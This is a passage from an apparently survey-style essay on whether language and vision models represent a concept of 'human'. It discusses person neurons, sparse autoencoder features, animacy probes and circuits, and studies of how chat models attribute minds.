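| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |

Yona and colleagues sorted the 200 names into people, places, organisations and everything else. In Qwen2.5-7B, 26 of the 48 people and 56 of the 82 places passed the suppression test. The people who passed include Abraham Lincoln, Will Smith, Thor and Krishna. Helen of Troy did not pass, and she has the same top neuron as the city of Troy, which did. The method finds neurons for Obama, Thor and Paris in the same way, and the researchers supplied the division into people and places.

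A search for single neurons will miss anyone the network represents with a combination. Sparse autoencoders can find some of these combinations. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that learns to approximate the first network's activations **x** as a sum of directions **d**, each with a strength *f* that is zero or positive:

$$\mathbf{x} \approx \mathbf{b} + f_1\mathbf{d}_1 + f_2\mathbf{d}_2 + \dots + f_n\mathbf{d}_n$$

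Here **b** is a constant. Training reduces the sum of the approximation error and a penalty for large strengths, so most strengths are zero for any given input. Each direction is called a feature. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a chat model from Anthropic, with up to 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 were active at a time.

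Some of these features were for famous people, such as the chemist Rosalind Franklin, whom Anthropic mentions in its summary of the work. The company reports that features of this type respond to pictures of their subject and to its name in many languages, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. So a feature for an individual in a system built mainly for conversation can be about as multimodal as a CLIP neuron.

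The features have the same problem with weak responses as the Trump neuron. Templeton and colleagues looked most closely at a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. Nearly all of its strongest activations were on references to the bridge, but weaker ones were also on other bridges and tourist attractions. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that naming the feature after its strongest examples gives a false sense of security, because the text usually has nothing to do with the bridge when the feature is active. The same caution applies to features named after people.

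In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) took 49,152 features that an autoencoder had found in GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and trained a second autoencoder to break each feature's direction into simpler parts. The feature for Albert Einstein split into parts for science and scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, German, electricity, and words beginning with a capital E.

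Of these parts, "famous people" comes closest to representing a kind of being, but it could equally represent the topic of celebrity, and it would leave out almost everyone alive. The parts also accounted for only 55% of the variation in the directions, so the rest could include a part for "human".

Leask and colleagues also explain why a large autoencoder tends to find features for individuals. Training penalizes each active feature, so using a single "Einstein" feature incurs a smaller penalty than combining "scientist", "German" and "famous". A smaller autoencoder trained on the same network may have only the general features. The number of person features therefore depends partly on the autoencoder size the researcher chooses.

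Some features that appear to represent people represent only names. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) trained a small autoencoder on a language model's activations for sentences in which one person gives something to another, such as "Anna and Tom went to the park, and Tom gave a ball to". For each of 16 first names, it found features that respond when that name is the recipient, but the names in these sentences don't refer to particular people.

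### From individuals to the kind

A network can have working neurons or features for particular people without representing what those people have in common. It might have separate ones for Obama, Lincoln and Paris, for example, but nothing that distinguishes the two people from the city. Similarly, a phone's contact list can hold entries for relatives and businesses without marking which are human beings, and adding more relatives wouldn't change that.

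Adding up the activations of all of a network's person neurons would be an unreliable way to detect humans. Neurons for 10,000 people would cover only about one in 800,000 of those now alive, so the total would be low for a stranger in front of the camera. It would also be high for some things that aren't human, such as a poster with a celebrity's name on it or the fictional character Spider-Man.

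Human brains don't seem to recognize human faces through cells for particular people either. In the 2005 experiment, the patients pressed a key to indicate whether each picture contained a human face, and they were almost always right, even about strangers. The cells for individuals didn't respond to most of those faces, so the patients must have relied on something else.

CLIP may also have a more general representation of people. It has neurons for birds, dogs and stringed instruments, each of which helps to identify a group of narrower classes. Goh and colleagues found these by examining how CLIP's neurons help to classify ImageNet pictures, but ImageNet has only three classes of people, so their analysis was unlikely to find a similar neuron for humans. *Sparse CLIP* (2026), which builds sparse features into the training of a CLIP-style model, reports features for "dog" and "cat" that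 respond to photographs, logos and written words. A similar feature for "human" would be much better evidence of a general concept of a human than neurons for individual celebrities, however many were found.

Failing to find a general representation of a person would not show that a model lacks one. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) observes that sparse autoencoders do not recover every concept a model would be expected to have. CLIP's neurons for regions suggest another way to miss a general representation. Its United States neuron often does not respond when a more specific one, such as the West Coast neuron, is active, though its Europe neuron does respond to the names of European cities. If CLIP's neurons for people behave like the United States neuron, a general "person" neuron would not respond to pictures of Trump, and researchers who searched for it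 with pictures of celebrities would miss it.

To test whether a network connects particular people with the concept of a human, researchers could look for a direction in its activations that separates people from other individual things, such as cities, films, famous dogs and gods. They would fit the direction on some of the people and test it on the rest. They could then increase the activation of one person's neuron on an otherwise blank input, as Goh and colleagues did for emotions. If the network makes the connection, activation along the "human" direction should rise too, but it should not rise when they do the same with a city's neuron. Removing the direction should make the network worse at judging whether Obama is a human being, but the network should still name his wife correctly.

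The test should include people who are unfamiliar to the network, because the most general features above the level of individuals may track familiarity rather than humanity. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) searched Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, for features that work across sports players, songs, cities and films. The features it found separate things the model has stored facts about from things it doesn't. A direction fitted only on famous people and obscure objects might be one of these features, in which case it would group a hit song with Abraham Lincoln. Sentences about an unnamed person, such as a nurse or a passer-by, avoid the problem because the network has no stored facts about that individual.

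## How language models separate human agents from things

Most sentences about people mention nobody famous, so a language model needs more than facts about individuals. It also has to predict what a nurse or a passer-by is likely to do, including actions such as apologising that a bridge can't perform. Linguists call the distinction between nouns like "nurse" and nouns like "bridge" animacy. It comes closer to a general concept of a human than a neuron for a celebrity does, and researchers have begun to trace how language models process it. However, animacy doesn't single out humans, because animals are animate too.

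### Two ways of ranking beings

Definitions of animacy vary. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2023), in *When Language Models Fall in Love*, define it as being both alive and sentient, which excludes trees. Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, count anything alive, sentient or capable of acting on purpose as animate, which includes trees and perhaps companies.

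Grammars usually treat animacy as a scale, with humans at the top, then animals, then objects. *The Cross-linguistic Role of Animacy in Grammar Structures* (Gregorio, Gay and colleagues, 2025) puts personal pronouns such as "I" and "you" higher still, and notes that several languages have strict grammatical rules based on animacy. *Embedding derived animacy rankings offer insights into the sources of grammatical animacy* (Li, 2025) gives the example of a dialect of Wambaya, an Australian language, which has one plural ending for humans, another for other animate beings and none for objects. English has milder effects, such as a preference for "John's book" over "the book of John". Closeness to the speaker also matters, so people may treat their own dog as more animate than one they don't know.

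Grammar places humans above animals, but people who rate the animacy of nouns directly place animals level with humans or slightly higher. Li reviews a study in which 126 students rated 72 nouns on a 100-point scale. Dogs, giraffes and squirrels averaged above 95, as did babies and mothers. Teachers, princes and queens scored around 90, about the same as worms and flies. In a larger study, 1,500 English speakers rated mammals and birds above humans for being alive, able to reproduce and likely to move. A network could therefore match the raters perfectly without having anything that singles out humans.

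### Reading animacy from a network's activations

Li tested which of the two orders appears inside two small language models, BERT and GPT-2. The study used about 50 common nouns for each of three categories (humans, animals and objects) and up to 30 sentences containing each noun. Averaging the activations for a noun over its sentences gives a list of numbers **e** for that noun at each layer. Li then subtracted the average for objects from the average for animals to get an animacy direction **a**, and scored every noun *w* by how far it lies along that direction:

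$$\mathbf{a} = \bar{\mathbf{v}}_{\text{animal}} - \bar{\mathbf{v}}_{\text{object}}, \qquad s_w = \mathbf{e}_w \cdot \frac{\mathbf{a}}{\lVert \mathbf{a} \rVert}$$

In all 12 layers of BERT, animals scored highest, humans came second and objects last. GPT-2 had the same order in every layer but the last, although the gap between animals and humans was statistically significant in only four layers. Li interprets this order as matching human ratings. People's grammar orders the categories differently, and Li concludes that this order must come from something other than word statistics, probably innate biases.

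The position of animals above humans is weaker evidence than it looks, because Li built the direction from animals. Suppose a network represents each noun with three numbers, for acting, zoology and social roles. A dog is (1, 1, 0), a nurse is (1, 0, 1) and a hill is (0, 0, 0), so the dog and the nurse score equally on acting. The direction "animals minus objects" gives the dog 1.41, the nurse 0.71 and the hill 0. If we use "humans minus objects" instead, the nurse gets 1.41 and the dog 0.71, so the order reverses without any change in the network.

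The finding that humans score above objects is more informative, because no nouns for humans were used to construct the direction. It suggests that these models represent people and animals as alike in some way that sets both apart from objects, which is evidence for animacy in the broad sense. None of the other studies compares humans with animals. Li left out the word "god", which could mean either a humanlike being or something abstract.

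An average leaves little room for memorising particular words. A trained probe has more, because it fits a separate weight to each of hundreds or thousands of activations and may learn which words are on the list of humans. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a test for this. They gave every word an arbitrary label, kept the label fixed wherever the word appeared, and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. Since the labels follow no rule, a probe can learn them only by memorising which word has which. The researchers call the difference between the two scores selectivity:

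$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

On ELMo, a language model from 2018, a linear probe scored 97.2% on 45 grammatical labels such as "plural noun" and 71.2% on arbitrary labels. The gap between the two scores, called selectivity, was 26.0 points. A probe that was itself a small neural network scored 97.3% on the real labels, but it did almost as well on the arbitrary ones, at 92.8%, so its selectivity was 4.5. With the linear probe, ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second gave higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0).

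This check matters for "human" because a word's label rarely changes with context. "Nurse" nearly always denotes a human and "bridge" almost never does, so a probe could memorise the label for each word. A control task might label "nurse" a thing and "bridge" a human throughout. Testing the probe on nouns absent from its training data is another good safeguard, since it can't have memorised their labels.

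Barez and colleagues write that high selectivity indicates that the representation genuinely encodes the property. High selectivity rules out memorising, but the probe could still be reading a correlated property. If a network represents only whether something talks and acts, a probe for "human" might still score 99% on a list of nurses, farmers, bridges and hills. If it scored 60% on its control task, its selectivity would be a high 39 percentage points.

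Low selectivity can also mislead. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that gets its answers by prompting the model. The method scored 74.48% on a control task with random labels, only 19.80 points below its score on real grammatical labels, so it looked like the least selective method in the comparison. The paper's other tests had pointed to the opposite conclusion. To explain the result, the paper questions the assumption that random labels must be absent from the representation. Activations that make it easy to tell which word is present also make any labelling by word easier to learn.

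### Stories in which objects act like people

Hanna and colleagues tested whether language models respond to animacy as people do. They used ten models of different sizes from the GPT-2, OPT and LLaMA families, and began with a benchmark called BLiMP. Each item is a pair of sentences that differ by a word or two, such as "Naomi had cleaned a fork" and "That book had cleaned a fork". A model gets the item right if it assigns a higher probability to the acceptable sentence. On 1,000 such pairs, all the models scored above 80%, and some beat the human annotators, who scored 87%. On 1,000 passive pairs, such as "Lisa was kissed by the boys" and "Lisa was kissed by the blouses", the models scored about 80% and people scored 86%.

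Some of BLiMP's animacy pairs contrast a human with another animal. *Animate, or Inanimate, That is the Question for Large Language Models* (Ranaldi, Pucci and Zanzotto, 2024), which reports similar tests on GPT-4 and other chat models, gives examples from the passive set in which "Galileo is concealed by the woman" is acceptable and "Galileo is concealed by the horse" is not. A horse is as alive as a woman and could also block someone's view of Galileo. In such pairs, the "animate" answer is the human one, although a model could also prefer it because women are more often mentioned as concealing people.

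A high score on either set might just reflect which words tend to occur together. A model could learn that "book" seldom comes before "cleaned" without representing anything about books. To get around this, Hanna and colleagues used stories from brain research in which an object acts like a person. In one, a nurse talks to an oar that has been in a boating accident. The oar cries, complains of a headache and thanks her for an aspirin. A second version replaces the oar with a sailor.

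When people listen to such stories, an electrical brain response called the N400 is stronger at words that don't fit. The oar causes a strong response at first, but by its third mention, the response is no different from the one to the sailor. The equivalent measure for a language model is surprisal, −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability the model assigns to the word. A probability of 1/8 gives a surprisal of 3, and a probability of 1/1,024 gives 10.

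Across 60 stories, surprisal at the object was high on first mention and then fell steeply, nearly to the level for the person. Most models still had a significant gap at the third mention, and only the largest had none. Part of the fall occurs because language models readily repeat words that have already appeared.

Another set of stories avoids the problem by testing an adjective that hasn't appeared earlier in the story. A girl sits next to a diamond that eats erasers, sings songs and talks to her. The story then calls the diamond either "foolish" or "valuable". In more than 90% of the stories, large models gave a higher probability to the adjective suited to the character than to the one suited to the object. Given only "The diamond was quite", they tended to favour the adjective suited to a gemstone. In a third set, a peanut smiles and is then amazed at winning the lottery. Surprisal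 at the verbs fell only slightly from the first sentence to the second, and the gap in surprisal between the peanut and a human winner was smaller in larger models.

Even these results don't require a representation of the diamond as animate. Hanna and colleagues point to a simple model, built by other researchers, that ignores the object and goes by the surrounding words. Songs and funny stories make "foolish" likely whoever is singing. So they reduced the context to a single verb, in 10,000 unfinished sentences such as "The chair spoke and began to". They compared the probabilities for the next word with those after "The chair began to" and after "The woman began to" (or another word for a human). The measure of difference was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, where *A*(*w*) is the probability of the word *w* after the human sentence and *O*(*w*) its probability after the odd one:

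$$D(A \parallel O) = \sum_w A(w)\log\frac{A(w)}{O(w)}$$

The difference between two sets of probabilities is zero when they are identical. In every model, adding a verb such as "commented" or "sighed" brought the predictions for an object closer to those for a human. In the OPT models, the predictions for a talking chair were closer to those for a human than to those for an ordinary chair, and the LLaMA models showed the same result more weakly. For "The kilt commented and started to", one model's most likely next words included "walk" and "laugh". The change didn't always happen. For example, the prediction for a telephone that sighed was still "ring". Verbs for mental acts had a slightly stronger effect than verbs for physical ones.

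This is good evidence that the models treat a noun according to what the thing does in the sentence as well as what it usually is. It is mixed evidence for a concept of humans, because a talking kilt satisfies "talks and acts" but not "human by descent", and the predictions moved towards those for a human. The models may also keep track of the kilt being a garment, but none of the sentences required that information. A model that represents biology correctly could well treat a cartoonist's peanut or a chatbot that apologises in the same way. Hanna and colleagues say that behavioural tests can't reveal how the models adjust their predictions.

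### Tracing animacy through four models

To find out how language models separate human agents from things, researchers intervene on the models' components. Most current language models consist of two kinds of components: attention heads, which move information from one word's position to another's, and MLPs (multilayer perceptrons), which transform the information at each position separately.

English speakers can say "the man that the woman is punching" or "the man who's being punched by the woman", and their choice depends partly on whether the woman is punching something animate, like a man, or inanimate, like a sandbag. In *Beyond Binary Animacy*, Li, Cong and Francis (2025) tested whether language models are sensitive to animacy in such choices. Their 2026 follow-up, which Punzo and colleagues cite, identified attention heads in GPT-2 Small that mediate the effect of animacy on the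 choice between active and passive. This is evidence that the model uses animacy, and use is the second requirement for a shared concept. It doesn't establish that the model uses a concept of a human, because a man and a sandbag differ in many other ways.

Punzo and colleagues looked for the whole chain of components involved in a simpler task, predicting whether a person or a thing comes next. They studied GPT-2 Small, Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 4B, using pairs of sentences of the form "The [noun] was [verb] by the" that differ only in the verb. For example, "The bridge was inspected by the" should continue with a person, such as an engineer, and "The bridge was flooded by the" with a thing, such as a storm.

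GPT 5.4 supplied the nouns and verbs in ten subject areas, such as vehicles, cooking and law. Combining them gave 20,000 pairs. The researchers discarded pairs that another model, Llama 3.3 70B, judged implausible, then pairs containing a word that any of the four models splits into pieces, which left 9,532.

Many different words could complete each sentence, so the researchers compared two long lists. List *A* holds between 401 and 450 nouns for persons, depending on the model, such as "officer" and "farmer". List *I* holds a similar number of nouns for things, events, substances and states. A language model gives every possible next word a raw score, called a logit, before converting the scores to probabilities. The measure for a sentence *x* is the average logit of the persons minus the average logit of the things:

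$$m(x) = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a \in A}\text{logit}(a \mid x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{i \in I}\text{logit}(i \mid x)$$

A model solves a pair if *m* is positive for the sentence that calls for a person and negative for the one that calls for a thing. For example, GPT-2's values of *m* for "The robe was tailored by the" and "The robe was faded by the" differ by 3.422. Punzo and colleagues give only the difference, but if the values were, for illustration, 1.600 and −1.822, GPT-2 would solve the pair.

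Guessing both signs at random would solve 25% of pairs, and the models solved between 45% and 50%. These percentages probably understate how sensitive the models are to the verbs, because the criterion is strict. A model that gives nouns for persons slightly high scores everywhere would fail a pair even if the verb moved the noun's score in the right direction.

The researchers then looked for the circuit responsible, meaning the components and connections that produce the difference. For each connection, they estimated how much *m* would change if the connection carried the signal from the other sentence in the pair. To do this, they multiplied the difference between the two signals by the gradient, the rate at which *m* responds to small changes in the signal. They averaged the gradient over several steps between the two sentences because it may vary from one step to the next.

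They then ranked the connections and tested the highest-ranked ones directly. They ran the model on the sentence that calls for a thing, replaced the signals on the chosen connections with those from the sentence that calls for a person, and measured *m* again. Faithfulness is the fraction of the original difference that this restores:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{thing}}}{m_{\text{person}} - m_{\text{thing}}}$$

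In the illustration, suppose the replacement raises *m* from −1.822 to 1.120. Faithfulness is then (1.120 + 1.822) / 3.422, or about 0.86. The researchers tested increasingly large sets of connections on only the pairs that the model solves, and kept the first set whose average faithfulness reached 0.85.

| Model | Pairs solved | Connections in the circuit | Faithfulness of the circuit | Faithfulness of the model without the top 20 |
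|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 49.5% | 1,342 | 0.86 | 0.01 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 49.7% | 16,806 | 0.92 | 0.03 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 45.9% | 4,992 | 0.88 | 0.06 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 45.1% | 12,017 | 0.86 | 0.02 |

Qwen's circuit contains 1.74% of the model's connections, while the other three models' circuits contain between 7% and 13%. These circuits are large compared with those other researchers have found for tasks such as comparing numbers or naming a country's capital. Equally large random sets of connections restored almost nothing. When Punzo and colleagues repeated the search with different samples of sentences, they found mostly the same connections.

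The 20 highest-ranked connections matter most. The last column shows what happened when the researchers disrupted only these, by feeding them the signals from the sentence that calls for a thing while the model processed the one that calls for a person. Almost none of the difference between the sentences survived. Disrupting each of the other groups of 20 they tried, from further down the ranking, left a faithfulness of at least 0.58. They also removed the circuit and searched the rest of the model for a backup, but found none.

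Cutting these connections destroys the behaviour, but it is less clear what information they carry. The two sentences in a pair differ only in the verb, and one of the highest-scoring connections runs from the input straight into the first MLP. Feeding that connection the other sentence's signal is close to swapping the verb, which would disrupt any task that depends on the verb. The connections may therefore carry information about the verb in general, rather than only about animacy. One could test this by disrupting the same 20 connections in "The robe was tailored by the" and comparing the scores of two nouns for persons, "tailor" and "pilot". If only animacy is lost, "tailor" should still score higher. If that preference disappears too, the connections carry information about the verb in general.

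The researchers' account of the circuit is consistent with either possibility. Verbs that call for a person and verbs that call for a thing are already separate in the first representation the models compute. The first MLP seems to prepare this information for later use, and later MLPs have most of the direct effect on the scores. The attention heads mainly pass information along the sentence. In Llama, it apparently moves from the verb to "by" and then to "the". The heads attend to almost the same positions in both sentences, so the difference is in the information they pass on.

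### New sentences and new nouns

A circuit for animacy in general should still work when the wording changes. Punzo and colleagues tested this in three ways. First, they kept their own lists of nouns but used new sentences from BLiMP, such as "Amanda was respected by some". Second, they kept their own sentences but replaced the nouns with names, comparing people's names with those of places, organisations, products and works. Third, they changed both. To make room for names, they cut the last word from each sentence, so that it ended in "by".

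Each percentage below is the share of sentences or pairs with the right sign. The arrows go from the full model's score to the score of the circuit alone. In the middle column, the full model scores 100% because the researchers kept only the pairs it solved.

| Model | New sentences, same nouns | Same sentences, names | New sentences, names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 85% → 95% | 69% | 86% → 5% |
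| Llama 3.2 3B | 89% → 91% | 89% | 94% → 17% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 92% → 70% | 83% | 84% → 47% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 84% → 33% | 79% | 94% → 52% |

The good results for GPT-2 and Llama in the first column could be misleading, because every BLiMP sentence requires an animate noun. A circuit that always favoured persons would score 100% without distinguishing anything. The middle column is a better test because it keeps the pairs, and the circuits partly carry over there. A new search using names found circuits that shared many connections with the originals. In Llama, 1,272 of the new circuit's 1,358 connections were also in the old one.

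When both the sentences and the nouns changed, the circuits failed. GPT-2's circuit picked the wrong side in 95% of cases, while the full model was right in 86%. The missing "the" can't fully explain this, since the middle column lacks it too. Punzo and colleagues conclude that the circuits do part of the models' computation of animacy and that other components do the rest. Their results therefore support a set of overlapping mechanisms, some tied to particular phrasings, better than a single quantity for "animate" that the model uses whenever animacy matters.

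### What the contrast leaves out

Even passing all three tests would not show that a circuit is specific to humans, as Punzo and colleagues stress. Their animate nouns all refer to people, and the alternative is always an inanimate cause. The contrast therefore can't show whether the models separate humans, agents, or living beings from everything else.

| Possible continuation | Human | Acts on purpose | Alive | Place in the experiment |
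|---|---|---|---|---|
| engineer | yes | yes | yes | person |
| storm | no | no | no | thing |
| dog | no | yes | yes | on neither list |
| vine | no | no | yes | on neither list |
| company | no | yes | no | on neither list, but names of organisations count as things |
| robot | no | arguably | no | a thing, since artefacts count as things |

The three middle columns agree on the engineer and the storm, which are typical of the two lists. The experiment counts "The tree was choked by the" as calling for a thing, although likely endings include a weed or a vine, which are both alive. The tests with names come closest to a useful comparison because people ordinarily describe organisations as acting on purpose, for instance when a publisher reviews a manuscript. The published results combine organisations with places and products. Scoring organisations separately would show whether the models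 group them with people.

None of these studies trained a probe to separate humans from animals, robots, AI systems, companies, gods and fictional characters, and there may be no published probe that does. Separate experiments test whether models attribute minds to such entities.

Some probes are labelled "human" and "AI", but they detect who wrote a text. In *LLM Self-Recognition*, Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder (2026) had language models write short summaries of BBC news articles and compared these with the BBC's own. They ran both summaries of each article through the model that had written one of them, averaged the activations over all the words in each summary, and trained a linear classifier on the averages. For Llama-3.1-8B, given a random model-written summary and a random human-written one, the classifier ranked them correctly 99.16% of the time, even when it had no access to the original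 article.

This result about authorship is impressive, but the probe does not detect the concept "human". It classifies texts by who wrote them, so it counts a journalist's summary of a flood as "human" and Llama's summary of a nurse's career as "AI". It might also rely on the BBC's house style, since all the human-written texts come from the BBC.

An experiment on the concept of a human would have to keep the behaviour the same and vary who or what performs it. A researcher could take the sentence "The ___ apologised to the guests" and fill the gap with a receptionist, a robot, an AI assistant, a hotel company, a goddess or a talking chimpanzee, so that every version describes something that talks and acts. The probe should use the activations at "guests", which appears in every version, so that it can't classify the sentences simply by the word at that position. The experiment would also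 need sentences about humans who do nothing, such as a guest asleep upstairs, so that the probe can't rely on action.

Researchers should leave one kind of nonhuman out of the training data at a time. If a probe is trained to separate people from animals, companies and gods, but not robots, how it classifies robots is evidence of what it learned. Fictional characters are harder to label because a character like Sherlock Holmes is human within his stories but is not a real person. Researchers could leave such characters out of training and report how the probe classifies them without scoring the result as right or wrong. A control task with arbitrary labels would help check whether the probe is just memorising its training examples.

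The last step would be to intervene on a prediction that depends on whether Alex is human. After "Alex, the hotel's new receptionist, apologised to the guests. At the end of the day, Alex needed to", a good model should give "sleep" a higher probability than "recharge", and the reverse if Alex is the hotel's new robot. Replacing the receptionist's value along the "human" direction with the robot's should make "recharge" more likely. The model should still represent Alex as equally able to apologise; otherwise, the direction also encodes agency. A chimpanzee called Alex would be a further check, because chimpanzees also need sleep. If the chimpanzee's value along the direction is similar to the receptionist's, the direction more likely represents living things than humans.

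## Which beings language models represent as having minds

A chimpanzee has a mind but isn't human, and believers say the same of gods and ghosts. A human embryo has no brain a week after conception, so it can't think. A network that represents which beings have minds may therefore group them differently from one that represents which beings are human, or from one that only handles animacy in sentences. But if a network attributed minds only to humans, "has a mind" could function as its concept of a human.

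### How people attribute minds

Mind perception is psychologists' term for how people judge whether something has a mind, and what kind. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026) describes accounts in which these judgments vary along one, two or three dimensions. The two-dimensional account distinguishes agency (capacities such as self-control and planning) from experience (sensing and feeling). The three-dimensional account splits agency into cognition and planning. People might credit a chess program with some agency but no experience, and a newborn with the reverse. Perceived agency affects whom people hold responsible, and perceived experience affects whose welfare they take into account.

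Pauketat and colleagues also ran four experiments in which 2,702 participants read about an AI described as autonomous, sentient, both or neither. Calling the AI sentient did more than calling it autonomous to increase how much mind participants attributed to it and how much moral consideration they gave AI. Calling it autonomous had a larger effect on how threatening AI seemed. A few words of description changed these judgments. Language models learn from text full of such descriptions, so a model could pick up how people talk about minds without estimating which things have minds.

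### How three chat models rate minds

Kim, Street and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs*, gave a questionnaire about minds to three small open chat models from 2024 (Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B). Fifteen of the questions come from a standard psychological test of how readily someone attributes mental states to nonhuman things. Each asks for a rating from 0 to 10, as in "To what extent does a cheetah experience emotions?" Five are about animals, five about technology such as cars and robots, and five about natural things such as mountains and the wind. The researchers added three questions about chatbots, three about humans and five about the model itself.

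The researchers asked each model each question 100 times in three conditions. The first used the ordinary chat model, and the second approximated how the model would answer without its safety training. In the third, they added a "consciousness direction" to the model's activations while it answered. They calculated this direction by taking the average activation for texts in which an AI affirms that it is conscious and subtracting the average for texts in which an AI denies it.

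For comparison, 500 US residents had answered the questions about animals, technology, natural things and chatbots in 2023. Nobody asked them about humans.

| Subject | People | Ordinary chat model | Effect of safety training removed | Consciousness direction added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | not asked | 7.00 | 7.57 | 7.11 |
| Animals | 6.25 | 4.04 | 5.59 | 7.54 |
| Chatbots | 2.57 | 2.41 | 4.39 | 6.95 |
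| Natural things | 2.36 | 2.26 | 4.33 | 6.99 |
| Technology | 1.86 | 1.88 | 3.66 | 6.82 |
| The model itself | not asked | 2.17 | 4.77 | 7.04 |

The rating for humans stayed near 7 throughout. Its rise to 7.57 was not statistically significant, although a test with only nine combinations of model and question could easily miss a modest change. Every other rating rose by more than 1.5 points when the researchers removed the effect of safety training, and by at least 3.5 points when they added the consciousness direction.

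Humans no longer stand out in the third condition, so their stable rating may not reflect a stable category of humans. The gap between humans and technology shrinks from 5.12 points to 0.29, and animals score slightly above humans. All six ratings end up close to 7, which would also happen if the intervention pushed the models towards one fairly high answer for any question of this kind. Asking the altered models to rate a car's durability or a mountain's speed would help rule that out.

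Kim and colleagues base the claim in their title, that asserting consciousness restores human beliefs, mainly on 95 other questions about subjects such as religion, values and hope. The questions come from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults. Adding the consciousness direction brought the models' answers closer to people's in all five areas tested. On a scale from −1 (no) to +1 (yes), for example, the models' average answer about life after death went from −0.73 to +0.53, while people averaged +0.61.

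On the questions about minds, the same intervention moved the models' answers further from people's. Across the four categories that people rated, the ordinary models' ratings differed from people's by an average of 0.6 points. The difference was 1.6 points without the effect of safety training and 3.8 with the consciousness direction. Only the rating for animals moved closer to people's. The models also attributed thought to mountains and televisions.

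Even the ordinary models' close match to people's ratings comes partly from averaging models that differ widely. Llama rated animals at 6.23, almost exactly as people did, while the two Gemma models rated them at 3.02 and 2.92. But Llama also rated natural things at 5.73, more than twice people's rating. The models' average rating of 2.41 for chatbots combines 5.65 from Llama with 0.75 and 0.83 from the Gemma models. None of the three models comes close to people's ratings in every category.

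The questionnaire also gives only a rough idea of where a model draws the line between beings with minds and beings without them. Its five animal questions are about a fish's free will, a cow's intentions, a cheetah's emotions, an insect's mind and a reptile's consciousness. Each animal appears with only one property, so the answers can't show whether a model attributes agency, experience or both to any particular animal. There are no questions about dogs or chimpanzees, and the human questions are about humans in general, so they don't cover newborns or coma patients.

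### Safety training and the direction for minds

The models' ability to infer what a character wants seems largely separate from their tendency to say that animals want things, so poor reasoning about minds probably does not explain the ordinary models' low ratings for animals. Kim and colleagues tested this with two benchmarks for theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe or want. In a typical item, the model reads a story about coworkers and judges whether one of them wanted to help another. Removing the effect of safety training changed accuracy by −1.43 percentage points on one benchmark and +0.17 on the other, and neither change was significant.

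To see how training produces this difference, the researchers compared directions inside Llama-3-8B before and after the training that turned it into a chat model. Their mind-attribution direction is the difference in average activation between answers that affirm a mind ("I believe the average robot" has consciousness) and answers that deny one. They built a theory-of-mind direction from correct and incorrect inferences about characters, and a safety direction from refusals of harmful requests and answers that comply. They measured the angle θ between two directions **u** and **v** through its cosine:

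$$\cos\theta = \frac{\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{v}}{\lVert\mathbf{u}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert}$$

If two directions are at 90°, their cosine is zero, and moving along one doesn't change the position along the other. At larger angles, moving along one means moving backwards along the other.

| Angle with the safety direction | Before chat training | After chat training |
|---|---|---|
| Mind attribution | 100° | 110° |
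| The model's own consciousness | 94° | 100° |
| Theory of mind | 86° | 86° |

After training, the model represents affirming a mind as further from refusing a harmful request and closer to complying with one. Kim and colleagues conclude that the model comes to represent mind attribution as if it were unsafe. The shift is modest, with the cosine for mind attribution going from about −0.17 to −0.34, where −1 would mean exact opposition.

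The subjects of the questions alone don't explain the shift. Chat training might simply make the model warier of talking about robots and chatbots, so the researchers ran a placebo test that kept the same subjects but replaced the mental properties with physical or functional ones. The new questions were about a robot's durability instead of its consciousness, for instance, or a cheetah's speed instead of its emotions. The direction built from them showed no significant shift relative to the safety direction (a change in cosine of +0.036, against −0.173 for mind attribution).

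However, the placebo doesn't separate claims about minds from controversial claims in general, because people dispute whether robots are conscious but not whether they can be durable. Kim and colleagues' results give some reason to suspect that safety training made the models less willing to endorse doubtful claims of many kinds. Removing the effect of safety training also increased belief in all 13 supernatural items on another questionnaire, from an average of 1.20 to 1.63 on a scale of 0 to 3. Some of these items, such as ghosts, involve minds, but astrology and crystal healing don't. A second placebo could use contested claims that don't involve minds, such as that a crystal can cure a headache.

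The angles also come from Llama alone, because the researchers lacked the original versions of the Gemma models. Llama's ratings changed least when the researchers removed the effect of safety training. Its rating for animals, for example, rose by 0.40, while Gemma-2-2B's rose by 2.97. It is not known whether the Gemma models, whose ratings changed more, also show a larger rotation.

### Characters that a model can play

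Training teaches a chat model to speak as a particular character, a helpful AI assistant, but the model can play other characters on request. If networks sorted characters into humans and nonhumans, the division should appear when a model plays both.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, had three larger open models play 275 roles, from lawyers and teenagers to ghosts and whales. For each role, they averaged the model's activations over its answers to 240 questions. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. In Llama 3.3 70B, these are the five roles at each end of the three leading directions:

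| Direction | One end | Other end |
|---|---|---|
| First | ghost, hermit, wraith, leviathan, bard | interpreter, tutor, evaluator, reviewer, consultant |
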